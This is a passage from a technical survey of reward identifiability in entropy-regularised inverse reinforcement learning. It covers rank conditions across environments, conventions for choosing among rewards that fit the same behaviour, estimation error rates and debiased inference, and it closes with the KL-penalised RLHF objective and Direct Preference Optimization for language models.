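The observer knows the left side, and the right side is linear in the unknown values V and Ṽ. There is one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state.

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

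w(s) − γE[w(s')|s,a] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')|s,a] for all s and a

holds only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. In other words, no shaping term of the first environment is also a shaping term of the second, apart from constants. Their theorem is that in value-distinguishing environments, the two policies determine the shared reward up to an added constant, if a shared reward exists.

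For the proof, suppose two different pairs of values solve the linear equations. Let w be the difference between the two solutions for V, and w̃ the difference between those for Ṽ. Subtracting one set of equations from the other shows that w and w̃ satisfy the equation in the definition, so one of them is constant. If w equals a constant c, the two solutions give rewards that differ by w(s) − γE[w(s')|s,a] = (1 − γ)c. If w̃ is constant, the same calculation with γ̃ shows that the rewards again differ by a constant.

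The converse also holds. If the environments are not value-distinguishing, some non-constant w and w̃ satisfy the equation. Adding w(s) − γE[w(s')|s,a] to the reward is then a shaping change in both environments, so it changes neither policy. The added term is not constant, because only constant potentials give constant shaping terms.

Adding a second environment also makes the model testable, because the linear equations may then have no solution. In the faulty environment, an agent that chooses "stay" in A with probability 0.595 must choose it in B with probability 0.571. Any other probability in B would mean that the agent isn't soft-optimal, or that its reward or temperature has changed.

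If the observer doesn't know the temperature but knows that both agents share it, two value-distinguishing environments determine the reward up to a positive scale and a constant.

The theorem assumes that both agents have the same R(s,a). If the true reward depends on the next state, its average over next states, R(s,a), generally changes with the transitions, and the equations above no longer apply. New transitions alone then cannot remove the ambiguity completely, because adding h(s) − γh(s') to R(s,a,s') leaves the policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. The observer would also have to see behaviour under a different discount factor.

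### Checking whether two environments are enough

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to check the definition by computing the rank of a matrix. For each action a, they place I − γT_a from the first environment beside I − γ̃T̃_a from the second, where T_a and T̃_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under that action and I is the identity matrix. They then stack the results for all actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank can never be 2n, because constant functions always solve the equation in the definition.

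For the original and faulty two-state environments, the matrix is:

| State and action | First environment: A | First environment: B | Second environment: A | Second environment: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, switch | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B, switch | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The matrix has rank 3, which is 2n − 1 for n = 2 states. Rolland and colleagues extend the condition to more experts, each of whom adds n columns. With three experts, the required rank is 3n − 1.

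Sometimes only the discount factor changes. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the next state whose expected value is the same for every action, whatever the current state. To see why this is enough, note that the equation in the definition becomes

w(s) − w̃(s) = E[γw(s') − γ̃w̃(s') | s,a]

The left side does not depend on the action, so the condition forces γw − γ̃w̃ to be constant. The equation then makes w − w̃ constant too. Since γ and γ̃ differ, both w and w̃ must be constant. The two-state environment satisfies the condition. If the agent's discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0 and the agent stays in B with probability 0.731, the reward gap in B is 1, so v(A) − v(B) is again 2.

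Rolland and colleagues first tried 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35, the required value, every time. They then used a grid of 100 cells on which a random step replaced the agent's move with a fixed slip probability. Two experts were enough to recover the reward up to a constant when they had the same discount factor of 0.9 and slip probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and also when they had the same slip probability and different discount factors. These tests confirm the algebra, but they assume exactly soft-optimal experts.

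The paper adds that its results hold for other strongly convex penalties in place of the entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's work suggests caution about this claim, because under some of these penalties, such as sparse Tsallis entropy, the best policy can give actions probability zero. An observer then learns only that such an action is not good enough to take, so rewards that differ by more than shaping can fit the same behaviour.

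### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

Some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many experts an observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its own current value. A bonus that depends on such a variable, like the nurse's extra pay for night weeks, never affects behaviour. This is true even if the variable follows different rules in different environments, as long as no agent can influence it.

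For the same reason, such a bonus does not harm predictions. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask when every reward that fits two experts also gives the right policy in a specific third environment. This happens exactly when adding the third environment raises the rank of the matrix by n, the number of new unknowns. Every change to the reward that was undetectable in the first two environments is then also undetectable in the third, so observing an expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward. This requirement is weaker than Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's because it covers one chosen environment instead of all of them.

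Two experiments illustrate the difference:

- In a windy version of the grid, with 400 states, the wind pushed the agent one extra step in a random direction. Experts who faced different wind patterns never identified the reward. After four of them, however, further experts added no information, and the inferred reward produced the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of them had faced.
- In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 states, the firm's productivity varied for reasons outside its control. Two experts who faced productivity shocks of different sizes, 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of 552 where identification needed 799. The data therefore left 248 free numbers instead of one. The condition for transfer still held for a third environment with shocks of 0.6.

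When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), the behaviour of the same two experts determined the reward exactly. Even the additive constant was fixed, because no weighted sum of those quantities is constant.

They also asked whether two discount factors in one environment are enough to predict behaviour at any other. They prove that they are if at least one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action gives the same distribution over final states. The condition isn't necessary, since predictions for a new discount factor were still correct on the grid, where moves fail to commute at the edges. Without any such condition, two discount factors may not be enough, as they show with a two-action example.

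### How different the environments must be

The rank condition either holds or fails, but real observers estimate policies from limited data. In the two-state example, changing the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.49 is enough in principle to tell the two rewards apart. They then predict that the agent will stay in B with probabilities of 0.500 and 0.506. The observer needs about 29,000 visits to B for this gap to equal two standard errors. If the discount factor changes to 0 instead, the predictions are 0.50 and 0.731, and 19 visits are enough.

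Cao and colleagues point out that the stability of the inferred reward depends on how well conditioned the linear equations are. One measure of conditioning is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. (The smallest is always zero because of the constants.) If this ratio is large, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

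Errors in the estimated transitions can also mislead an observer, because a tiny change can turn a matrix that fails the rank condition into one that passes. Rolland and colleagues give a safeguard. Let ε be the largest error in any estimated transition matrix, measured in the spectral norm, and σ the second-smallest singular value of the matrix built from the estimates. The true environments satisfy the rank condition if

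σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ, γ̃)

where |A| is the number of actions. For the faulty two-state environment, σ is about 0.38 and the right side equals ε, so the conclusion survives fairly large errors. The number of samples needed to reach a given ε grows in proportion to 1/ε².

### Choosing what to observe

An observer who can influence the environment can create useful changes rather than wait for them. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a repeated game in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with a softmax over its expected rewards. The leader's policy serves as the follower's environment.

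Suppose a ranger patrols the north of a park half the time and the south the other half, and a poacher chooses between the river and the forest without knowing where the ranger is. The river is worth 2 more to the poacher than the forest when the ranger is in the north, and 2 less when the ranger is in the south. These differences average to zero, so the poacher picks each place half the time, just as an indifferent poacher would. If the ranger always patrols the north, the first poacher goes to the river with probability 0.881 at a temperature of 1, while the indifferent one still goes half the time. The random patrols hid the difference between the two poachers' rewards by averaging it out, as random transitions do in next-state redistribution.

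Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader that keeps to one fixed policy cannot learn enough from the follower's responses to guarantee a near-optimal strategy, whichever policy it picks and however long it watches. They therefore let the leader choose policies that reveal the most about the follower's reward. If that reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the leader's loss after K rounds is at most of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that in the hardest games no method can make the loss shrink faster than 1/√K.

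## Assumptions that single out one reward, and how it is estimated

An observer often sees an agent in only one environment. Even with the temperature α fixed by convention, the policy then leaves one free number per state, the soft value v(s). The observer has to add a restriction to single out one reward.

A restriction on the reward is a convention if every policy that gives all actions positive probability fits some reward that obeys it. No behaviour can contradict such a restriction, so it only narrows the choice among rewards that fit equally well. Any other restriction is a testable assumption about the agent, because some behaviour would refute it.

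### A reward that stays constant until a deadline

When a task lasts exactly T steps, the policy usually changes as the deadline approaches. If the reward can also change over time, the policy leaves one number per state undetermined at every step. In 2021, Kim and colleagues showed that if the reward stays constant over time, the policy can determine it up to an additive constant. They studied environments with no randomness or final reward. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to any known final reward g.

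The last decision before a deadline is a one-step problem, so it reveals the differences in reward between actions in each state. Earlier decisions also depend on the value of later states. A deadline therefore helps identify the reward in the same way as a second environment with a different discount factor.

Suppose an agent in the two-state example makes two decisions, starting in A, with α = 1, γ = 0.5 and no final reward. Its rewards are those with v(A) = 2 from the earlier table. At the last decision it stays in A with probability 0.595 and in B with probability 0.731, so the reward gaps between staying and leaving are 0.386 in A and 1 in B. At the first decision it stays in A with probability 0.773, which gives log odds of 1.224. This is 0.838 more than the reward gap in A. The excess is γ times the difference between the soft values of A and B at the last step, so that difference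 is 1.675. The observer can then calculate all four rewards up to a common constant.

For longer tasks, it helps to look at whole paths. In a deterministic environment with γ = 1, which a fixed number of steps allows, the soft values cancel along a path:

α Σ_t log π_t(a_t|s_t) = Σ_t R(s_t,a_t) + g(s_T) − V_0(s_0)

The log odds between two paths from the same start therefore reveal the difference in their total rewards. To work back to individual rewards, the observer needs paths that visit the states in sufficiently different proportions. Cao and colleagues turn this into two conditions:

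- Full access: from the starting state, the agent can be in any state at its last decision.
- Full action-rank: list the expected discounted number of visits to each state under every sequence of actions. With n states, n of these lists must be linearly independent.

If full access and full action-rank both hold, at most one time-independent reward fits the policy, up to an additive constant. If only full access holds, other rewards fit too.

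Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state example. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. They use seven decisions, the number required by their general bound, although five are enough in this example and four are not.

| Decisions | Some paths from A | Visits to A, B and C | Reward identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ABAB, ABAC, ACBA | (2,2,0), (2,1,1), (2,1,1) | No |
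| 5 | ABABA, ABACB, ACBAC | (3,2,0), (2,2,1), (2,1,2) | Yes |
| 7 | ACBACBA, ABACBAB, ABABABA | (3,2,2), (3,3,1), (4,3,0) | Yes |

With four decisions, every path visits A twice and spends its other two steps in B or C. Adding 1 to the reward in A and subtracting 1 from the reward in B and C leaves each path's total reward unchanged.

Cao and colleagues prove that a deadline helps identify the reward only if there is some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. No deadline helps with the nurse who alternates between day and night weeks, because the date alone determines which kind of week she is in.

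Behaviour can also contradict the assumption. Suppose an agent in the two-state environment makes three decisions, with no final reward. It stays in A with probability 0.8 at the first decision, then chooses evenly at the last two, whichever state it is in. If the reward were constant, the last decision would imply that the two actions have equal rewards in each state, and the middle one would imply that A and B are equally good. The agent would then choose evenly at the first decision too, so no constant reward fits its behaviour.

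### A reward that depends only on the state

An agent may care about where it is and not about what it does to get there. Any preference between two actions must then come from the states they lead to. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward R(s) fits a policy if and only if some function v satisfies

α log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = γ( E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,b] )

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. This follows from the general formula for the reward, which must now give the same number for every action in a state.

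In the two-state example, a state-only reward would make the log odds of staying in A equal to 0.5(v(A) − v(B)) and the log odds of staying in B equal to 0.5(v(B) − v(A)), which is the negative of the first. An agent that stays in A with probability 0.8 would therefore have to stay in B with probability 0.2. The agent in the example stays in B half the time, so no state-only reward fits it.

Cao and colleagues also analyse a case with continuous states, where the reward is quadratic and the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise. If the noise has constant size, a state-only reward fits only a controller whose average action completely cancels the current state's effect on the next state. Because the reward doesn't depend on the action, the controller has no reason to correct a deviation gradually. A heating controller that closes half of the temperature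 gap at each step is therefore inconsistent with a state-only reward.

Rewards that depend on the action also fit a policy that passes the test, so passing does not prove that the reward depends only on the state. If a policy fails, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v that comes closest by least squares. In the two-state example, this gives v(A) − v(B) = 1.386 and a reward that favours staying over switching by 0.693 in both states. One could read this difference in reward as a fixed penalty for switching.

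If a state-only reward exists, it is unique up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of the next state whose expected value does not depend on the action. This is also the condition under which behaviour under two discount factors identifies a general reward.

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine gave a simpler condition in their 2018 work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward model to tell an expert's behaviour from an imitator's. Cao and colleagues call this condition reward-decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the environment is reward-decomposable if chains of these links connect all the states.

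Behaviour does not single out one reward in the three-state environment. The agent enters A only from B, and B leads only to A, so no state leads to both A and another state. When there is no deadline, adding 1 to the reward in B and subtracting 1/γ from the reward in A does not change behaviour.

Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues did not state the role of the actions precisely, and that on some readings their condition is too weak. For example, in an environment with one action and random transitions, every state may be linked to every other, yet behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. The corrected result also requires either that transitions are deterministic or that each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Reward-decomposability is then necessary and sufficient.

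### Conventions

The simplest convention sets v = 0 everywhere. The reward is then α log π(a|s), the log-policy reward. Computing it requires no knowledge of the transitions or the discount factor.

Economists more often give one reference action, such as doing nothing, a reward of zero in every state. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action, and let log π stand for the vector of its log probabilities in each state. Setting its reward to zero in the general formula gives

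0 = α log π + v − γTv

Solving for v gives

v = −α (I − γT)⁻¹ log π

The inverse exists because γ is below 1, so every policy has exactly one reward of this kind. Since (I − γT)⁻¹ = I + γT + γ²T² + …, v(s) is the discounted sum of −α log π that the agent would accumulate from s by always taking the reference action. A state has a high value if the agent rarely takes the reference action there or in the states that would follow.

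If "switch" is the reference action in the two-state example, −log π(switch) is 1.609 in A and 0.693 in B, and the formula gives v(A) = 2.608 and v(B) = 1.997. The rewards for staying are log 0.8 + 0.5 × 2.608 = 1.081 in A and log 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.997 = 0.305 in B.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this convention. Instead of fixing the reward of one action, it fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

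Σ_a ν(a|s) R(s,a) = g(s)

The user chooses the weights ν and the averages g. With g = 0, putting all the weight on one action gives the reference-action convention, and equal weights make the rewards in each state average zero.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the agent's long-run behaviour.

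These conventions give quite different rewards for the same policy. The last column of the table shows what each reward predicts after the fault described earlier, which sends the agent from A to B whatever action it takes.

| Convention | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | Predicted probability of "stay" in A after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy reward | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.800 |
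| "Switch" has reward 0 | 1.081 | 0 | 0.305 | 0 | 0.747 |
| "Stay" has reward 0 | 0 | −1.856 | 0 | 0.470 | 0.865 |
| Rewards in each state average 0 | 0.637 | −0.637 | 0.056 | −0.056 | 0.782 |
| Least squares | 0.366 | −0.902 | −0.222 | −0.340 | 0.780 |

The choice also matters for comparisons between agents. If two agents in the same environment pursue the same reward at different known temperatures, a fixed choice of ν and g assigns both the same reward. The log-policy and least-squares conventions generally assign them different rewards, because they depend on each agent's own policy.

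A researcher may also believe that the reference action really has zero reward in every state. This is a substantive claim about the agent, but behaviour in one environment cannot test it, because every policy is consistent with some reward that satisfies it.

### Sparse and low-rank rewards

Some methods favour rewards with few non-zero entries. Belomestny and colleagues mention penalties that encourage sparsity as one way to choose among rewards. Sparsity can be a convention or an assumption, depending on how one states it.

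Choosing the sparsest reward that fits is a convention, because such a reward always exists. It may not be unique. In the two-state example, the observer can set any two of the four reward values to zero by choosing v(A) and v(B), but never three, so six reward functions tie for sparsest.

In practice, methods often minimise the sum of the absolute rewards instead of counting zeros, but rewards still tie here. Shaping cannot change the sum of the two reward gaps between staying and switching, which is 1.386, so the absolute rewards must add up to at least that much. Any reward that is non-negative for staying and non-positive for switching reaches this minimum, including two in the table.

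By contrast, the claim that at most one of the four rewards is non-zero is an assumption, and the agent's policy refutes it.

The same applies to assuming that the reward matrix has low rank. This matrix has a row for each state and a column for each of k actions. The reference-action convention sets one column to zero, so every policy fits a reward matrix of rank at most k − 1. The assumption that the rank is below k − 1 can fail, and it fails for most policies when there are many more states than actions.

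Modelling the reward as a weighted sum of known features is also an assumption when there are fewer features than independent choice probabilities. Estimation methods often rely on this assumption, as in the earlier model of the firm's investment decisions.

### Which predictions depend on the convention

The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that once a researcher has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the reward of a reference action, choice probabilities and transitions determine all the other rewards. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues later asked which predictions would be the same under any convention for singling out one reward.

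One can check a prediction by taking two rewards that differ by a shaping term F, applying the proposed change to both, and seeing whether the results still differ by a shaping term.

| Proposed change | Does the predicted behaviour depend on the convention? |
|---|---|
| Pay or charge a known amount for some actions | No, the difference is still F |
| Remove actions from the menu | No, F is still a shaping term for the remaining actions |
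| Multiply all rewards by the same factor k | No, kF is a shaping term |
| Multiply the reward of one action by k | In general yes |
| Add a new action with a stated reward | In general yes |
| Change the transitions or the discount factor | In general yes |

For example, adding 1 to the reward for switching from A lowers the agent's probability of staying there from 0.80 to 0.63. The prediction is the same for every row of the earlier table. Doubling the reward for staying in A, however, makes staying more attractive if that reward is 1.081, makes it less attractive if the reward is −0.223, and has no effect if the reward is zero.

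Shaping also leaves comparisons between fixed policies unchanged if the transitions and discount factor stay the same, because it shifts every policy's value equally. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* points out that the log-policy reward is therefore enough to determine which of two policies does better under the agent's reward, without searching for a more plausible reward.

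### Estimating the policy and then the reward

If an estimation method has no explicit convention for selecting one reward, details of the algorithm determine which reward it returns. Cao and colleagues fitted a reward and a soft value function to a known policy in a random environment with ten states and five actions. They started the optimiser from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward.

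*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes a method called GenPQR that separates the two tasks. A user first chooses ν and g. The method then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state. The logarithms of its predicted probabilities estimate log π.
2. Estimate the function Q that satisfies Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[W(s')|s,a], where W(s) = Σ_b ν(b|s)Q(s,b). The method starts from Q = 0, calculates the right side for each recorded transition, fits a regression to the results, and repeats.
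3. Set R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − W(s) + g(s).

Substituting the equation for Q into the last line gives R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) − W(s) + γE[W(s')|s,a]. This is the log-policy reward shaped with the potential −W, so it fits the policy. The weighted average of R in each state is W(s) − W(s) + g(s) = g(s), which satisfies the convention. Q here is an ordinary value function for the policy ν, so standard software can estimate it.

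DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues, needs a reference action and runs part of its estimation only on the transitions that follow that action. The GenPQR paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR in a simulation where the reference action's true reward was zero, using the same policy estimate for both.

| Recorded trajectories | Share of choices that were the reference action | Mean squared error, DeepPQR | Mean squared error, GenPQR |
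|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The advantage is largest when data are scarce and shrinks as the reference action becomes well covered.

Researchers can estimate g from additional data instead of choosing it arbitrarily. In a test with 20 actions, a second data set contained states and noisy measurements of the reward, but not actions. The average measurement in each state estimates the agent's average reward there, so the researchers used it as g and the agent's own policy as ν. With 5,000 trajectories in the second data set, the mean squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with a reference action. With 100 trajectories, the two methods were about equally accurate. This approach requires reward measurements in the same units as the temperature, which real data may not provide.

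### How quickly the error shrinks

For GenPQR with n recorded transitions, the paper bounds the typical error in the reward by a quantity of order

(1/(1 − γ)) × ( ε + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(p n)) )

multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the actions in ν. Here d_Q and d_π measure the complexity of the models for Q and for the policy, p is the lowest probability of any action, and ε is the error that would remain with unlimited data because the model for Q is too simple. Apart from ε, quadrupling the data halves the bound. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

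The least-squares convention avoids that factor. Belomestny and colleagues estimate the policy by maximum likelihood, then subtract the part of α log π that a shaping term can reproduce. This subtraction is an orthogonal projection, which never makes an error larger, so the error in the reward is at most the error in α log π. However, the exact projection requires the transition probabilities and the long-run distribution of states, and having to approximate them when they are unknown adds error.

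Belomestny and colleagues also show how much harder estimation becomes with flexible models. If the state has d continuous dimensions and the soft Q-function has smoothness b (roughly, b derivatives), the squared error shrinks like N^(−2b/(2b+d)) in the number of observations N, up to logarithmic factors. With four dimensions and two derivatives, the error itself shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They prove that no method can achieve a better exponent, even when the shaping term is known, so the difficulty comes from learning the policy, not from the choice of convention.

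Reward estimates converge faster under stronger assumptions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* models the reward as a weighted sum of known features in a task with a fixed number of steps. Its method chooses the weights that minimise the gap between the recorded behaviour's total of reward and entropy and the highest total attainable. The squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Earlier results for this kind of method gave only 1/√n for a related measure of fit. A lower bound shows that 1/n is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the model is correct and transitions are deterministic. If no weighted sum of the features describes the agent exactly, the method converges to the best-fitting one at the same rate.

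The paper measures the error in the weights by its effect on behaviour, so these results do not require a convention. If some combination of the features is a shaping term, changing the weights in that direction does not affect the policy and does not count as an error. A small error by this measure therefore does not mean the method has identified every weight.

The paper also compares its method with maximum likelihood. The two give the same answer when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, their objectives differ by terms that reflect whether the agent was lucky in where it ended up. These terms average to zero, so the two methods agree given unlimited data. With finite data, the terms can give the likelihood several local optima, whereas the paper's objective remains convex and is easier to optimise.

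### Confidence intervals for predictions

A researcher may be less interested in the reward itself than in a prediction, such as how behaviour would change if one option disappeared. Flexible machine-learning estimates of the policy tend to bias such predictions, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for that bias.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* estimates this bias from the data and removes it. The corrected estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n and is approximately normally distributed, even if the policy estimate converges more slowly. The error in log π only needs to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), provided that the estimates used in the correction are also accurate enough.

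In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 97 per cent of the time. For the value of an agent that adapts to a smaller menu, the intervals contained the true value in 90 per cent of simulations with 2,500 trajectories and 94 per cent of those with 10,000.

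The paper applies the method to two classic data sets. The first covers 731 episodes of acute illness among employed Americans in 1987. Each day, the patient chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor, and the researchers predicted what would happen if patients could not see a doctor in the first three days. The second covers 2,104 couples' choices of contraception, and the researchers removed sterilisation as an option.

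| Estimate | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in discounted number of doctor visits | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.232 |
| Change in discounted number of births | −0.006 | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| Reward for missing work without seeing a doctor, first day of illness | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.859 |

The first two rows do not depend on the convention and barely change with the assumed discount factor. The intervals for births all include zero, since most couples who would have chosen sterilisation switch to temporary contraception. The last row uses the convention that working without seeing a doctor has zero reward, and its estimate rises almost fivefold across the three discount factors. That convention also treats a day at work as equally pleasant however ill the patient is, so these numbers do not measure how patients feel.

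The estimated value of the patients' behaviour rises by about 0.4 when the early visits disappear, but this does not mean that patients would be better off. The calculation counts only the reward and leaves out the entropy bonus, or in the economists' version the private shocks that lead a patient to see a doctor on a particular day. If the value includes the bonus or the shocks, removing an option can never raise it, because patients could already have chosen not to use that option.

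### Actions that the agent rarely takes

All of these methods depend on log π, which is hard to estimate for rare actions. If an agent takes an action with probability p, the standard error of log π estimated from N visits to the state is about √((1 − p)/(pN)). With 1,000 visits, the standard error is about 0.06 for p = 0.2 but 0.3 for p = 0.01. If the action never appears in the record, its estimated probability is zero, and the logarithm is minus infinity.

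The usual remedy is to set a minimum probability, but this limits the size of the inferred reward gaps. At α = 1, a minimum of 0.001 means that no action's estimated soft Q-value can be more than 6.9 below the best action's. For actions that never appear in the record, the minimum determines the estimate.

Under the reference-action convention, rare actions cause the largest errors in the inferred reward when the reference action is itself rare. An error in the reference action's log probability in one state affects v in every state from which that action can lead there. In the two-state example with "switch" as the reference, overestimating log π(switch|A) by 0.3 (a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.2) lowers the inferred reward for staying by 0.29 in A and by 0.1 in B, even if the estimates for B are exact.

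In the GenPQR paper's experiments, raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced recorded reference actions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 because its regression uses the transitions after every action. GenPQR still requires data that cover the actions that ν weights, so a common action is a better reference than a rare one.

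Belomestny and colleagues' bound grows only with powers of the logarithm of 1/p, while GenPQR's grows with 1/√p. Both bounds weight errors by how often the agent makes each choice, so a large error for a rare action hardly affects them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also weights errors by their effect on observed behaviour. Its method uses features to infer the rewards of rare actions from those of common ones, which works only as well as the features describe both.

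This weighting suits an observer who wants to predict more of the same behaviour. It is a poor measure of how accurately a method predicts what happens if a rare action becomes common, for example because its alternatives disappear. Rare actions are a direct problem for the debiased estimates, because the correction terms divide by π(a|s). If a new policy often takes an action that the agent took once in 1,000 choices, each recorded instance can receive a weight close to 1,000, so a handful of observations determines the result. The supporting theory assumes that every action's probability stays above some positive minimum.

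## Reference policies and language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Its policy π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses. They then train it to earn high rewards from a second model, which has learned how to reward responses from people's comparisons of them.

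During this training, a penalty keeps the model close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model's responses varied and stops the model from moving towards responses for which the learned reward is inaccurate.

### From an entropy bonus to a penalty

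For a given prompt, the model maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. (Some papers use β for an inverse temperature, which is a different quantity.) Writing out the divergence turns the objective into

E[ r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x) ] + β H(π(·|x))

This is the maximum-entropy objective with temperature α = β and the reward r + β log π_ref. The softmax rule therefore gives the solution:

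π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference policy makes all responses equally likely, the policy is the ordinary softmax. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps probability zero whatever its reward, so we can't infer that reward from behaviour.

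### When two rewards produce the same model

Suppose two models share a reference policy. The pairs (r₁, β₁) and (r₂, β₂) give the same policy if and only if some function f of the prompt satisfies

r₂(x,y) = (β₂/β₁) r₁(x,y) + f(x)

This follows from applying the one-step theorem to the rewards r + β log π_ref, with prompts as states and responses as actions. The reference terms cancel because rescaling β₁ log π_ref by β₂/β₁ gives β₂ log π_ref.

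If the reference policies differ, they no longer cancel, and the condition becomes

r₂(x,y) = (β₂/β₁) r₁(x,y) + β₂ log( π_ref,1(y|x) / π_ref,2(y|x) ) + f(x)

Consider a prompt with two possible responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The second response's reward is 2 higher. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response by e², from 0.25 to 1.85, so its probability rises to 0.649. An observer who sees only this trained policy can explain it with many combinations of reference and reward:

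| Assumed reference probabilities | Implied reward advantage of the second response at β = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.351, 0.649 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | −1.58 |

In the last row, the model usually gives the response with the lower reward. The policy alone therefore doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour comes from the reward and how much from the reference.

The same training can often be described with different reference policies, and the reward depends on which one is chosen. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this as maximising the teacher's log probability plus an entropy bonus. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows that it also maximises the reward log π_teacher − log π_ref with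 a KL penalty for moving away from π_ref, which can be any policy that gives every token positive probability.

*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) adds an explicit reward and penalises the student for departing from the teacher, whereas standard RLHF penalises departures from the initial model. An observer who mistook the student's initial model for the reference policy would attribute the teacher's influence to the reward.

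### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF usually learns its reward from pairs of responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Adding f(x) to the reward changes the rewards of both responses to a prompt by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same and comparisons cannot reveal f(x). For a given β and reference policy, the trained policy doesn't depend on f(x) either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues therefore put two rewards in the same class if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

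Solving the formula for the trained policy for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But the term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so dropping it leaves a reward in the same class:

β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that each class contains exactly one reward of this form, provided that π_ref gives every response positive probability. Suppose two such rewards, from policies π and π′, differed by f(x). Then π′ would equal π times exp(f(x)/β). Since each policy's probabilities add up to 1, f(x) must be zero. In the example, the reward of this form is −0.82 for one response and 1.18 for the other, which are still 2 apart.

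Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts this representative into the Bradley–Terry formula. The predicted probability that people prefer y₁ becomes

σ( β log( π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

DPO then adjusts the language model to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible under this formula. It doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, because the language model's probabilities define the reward.

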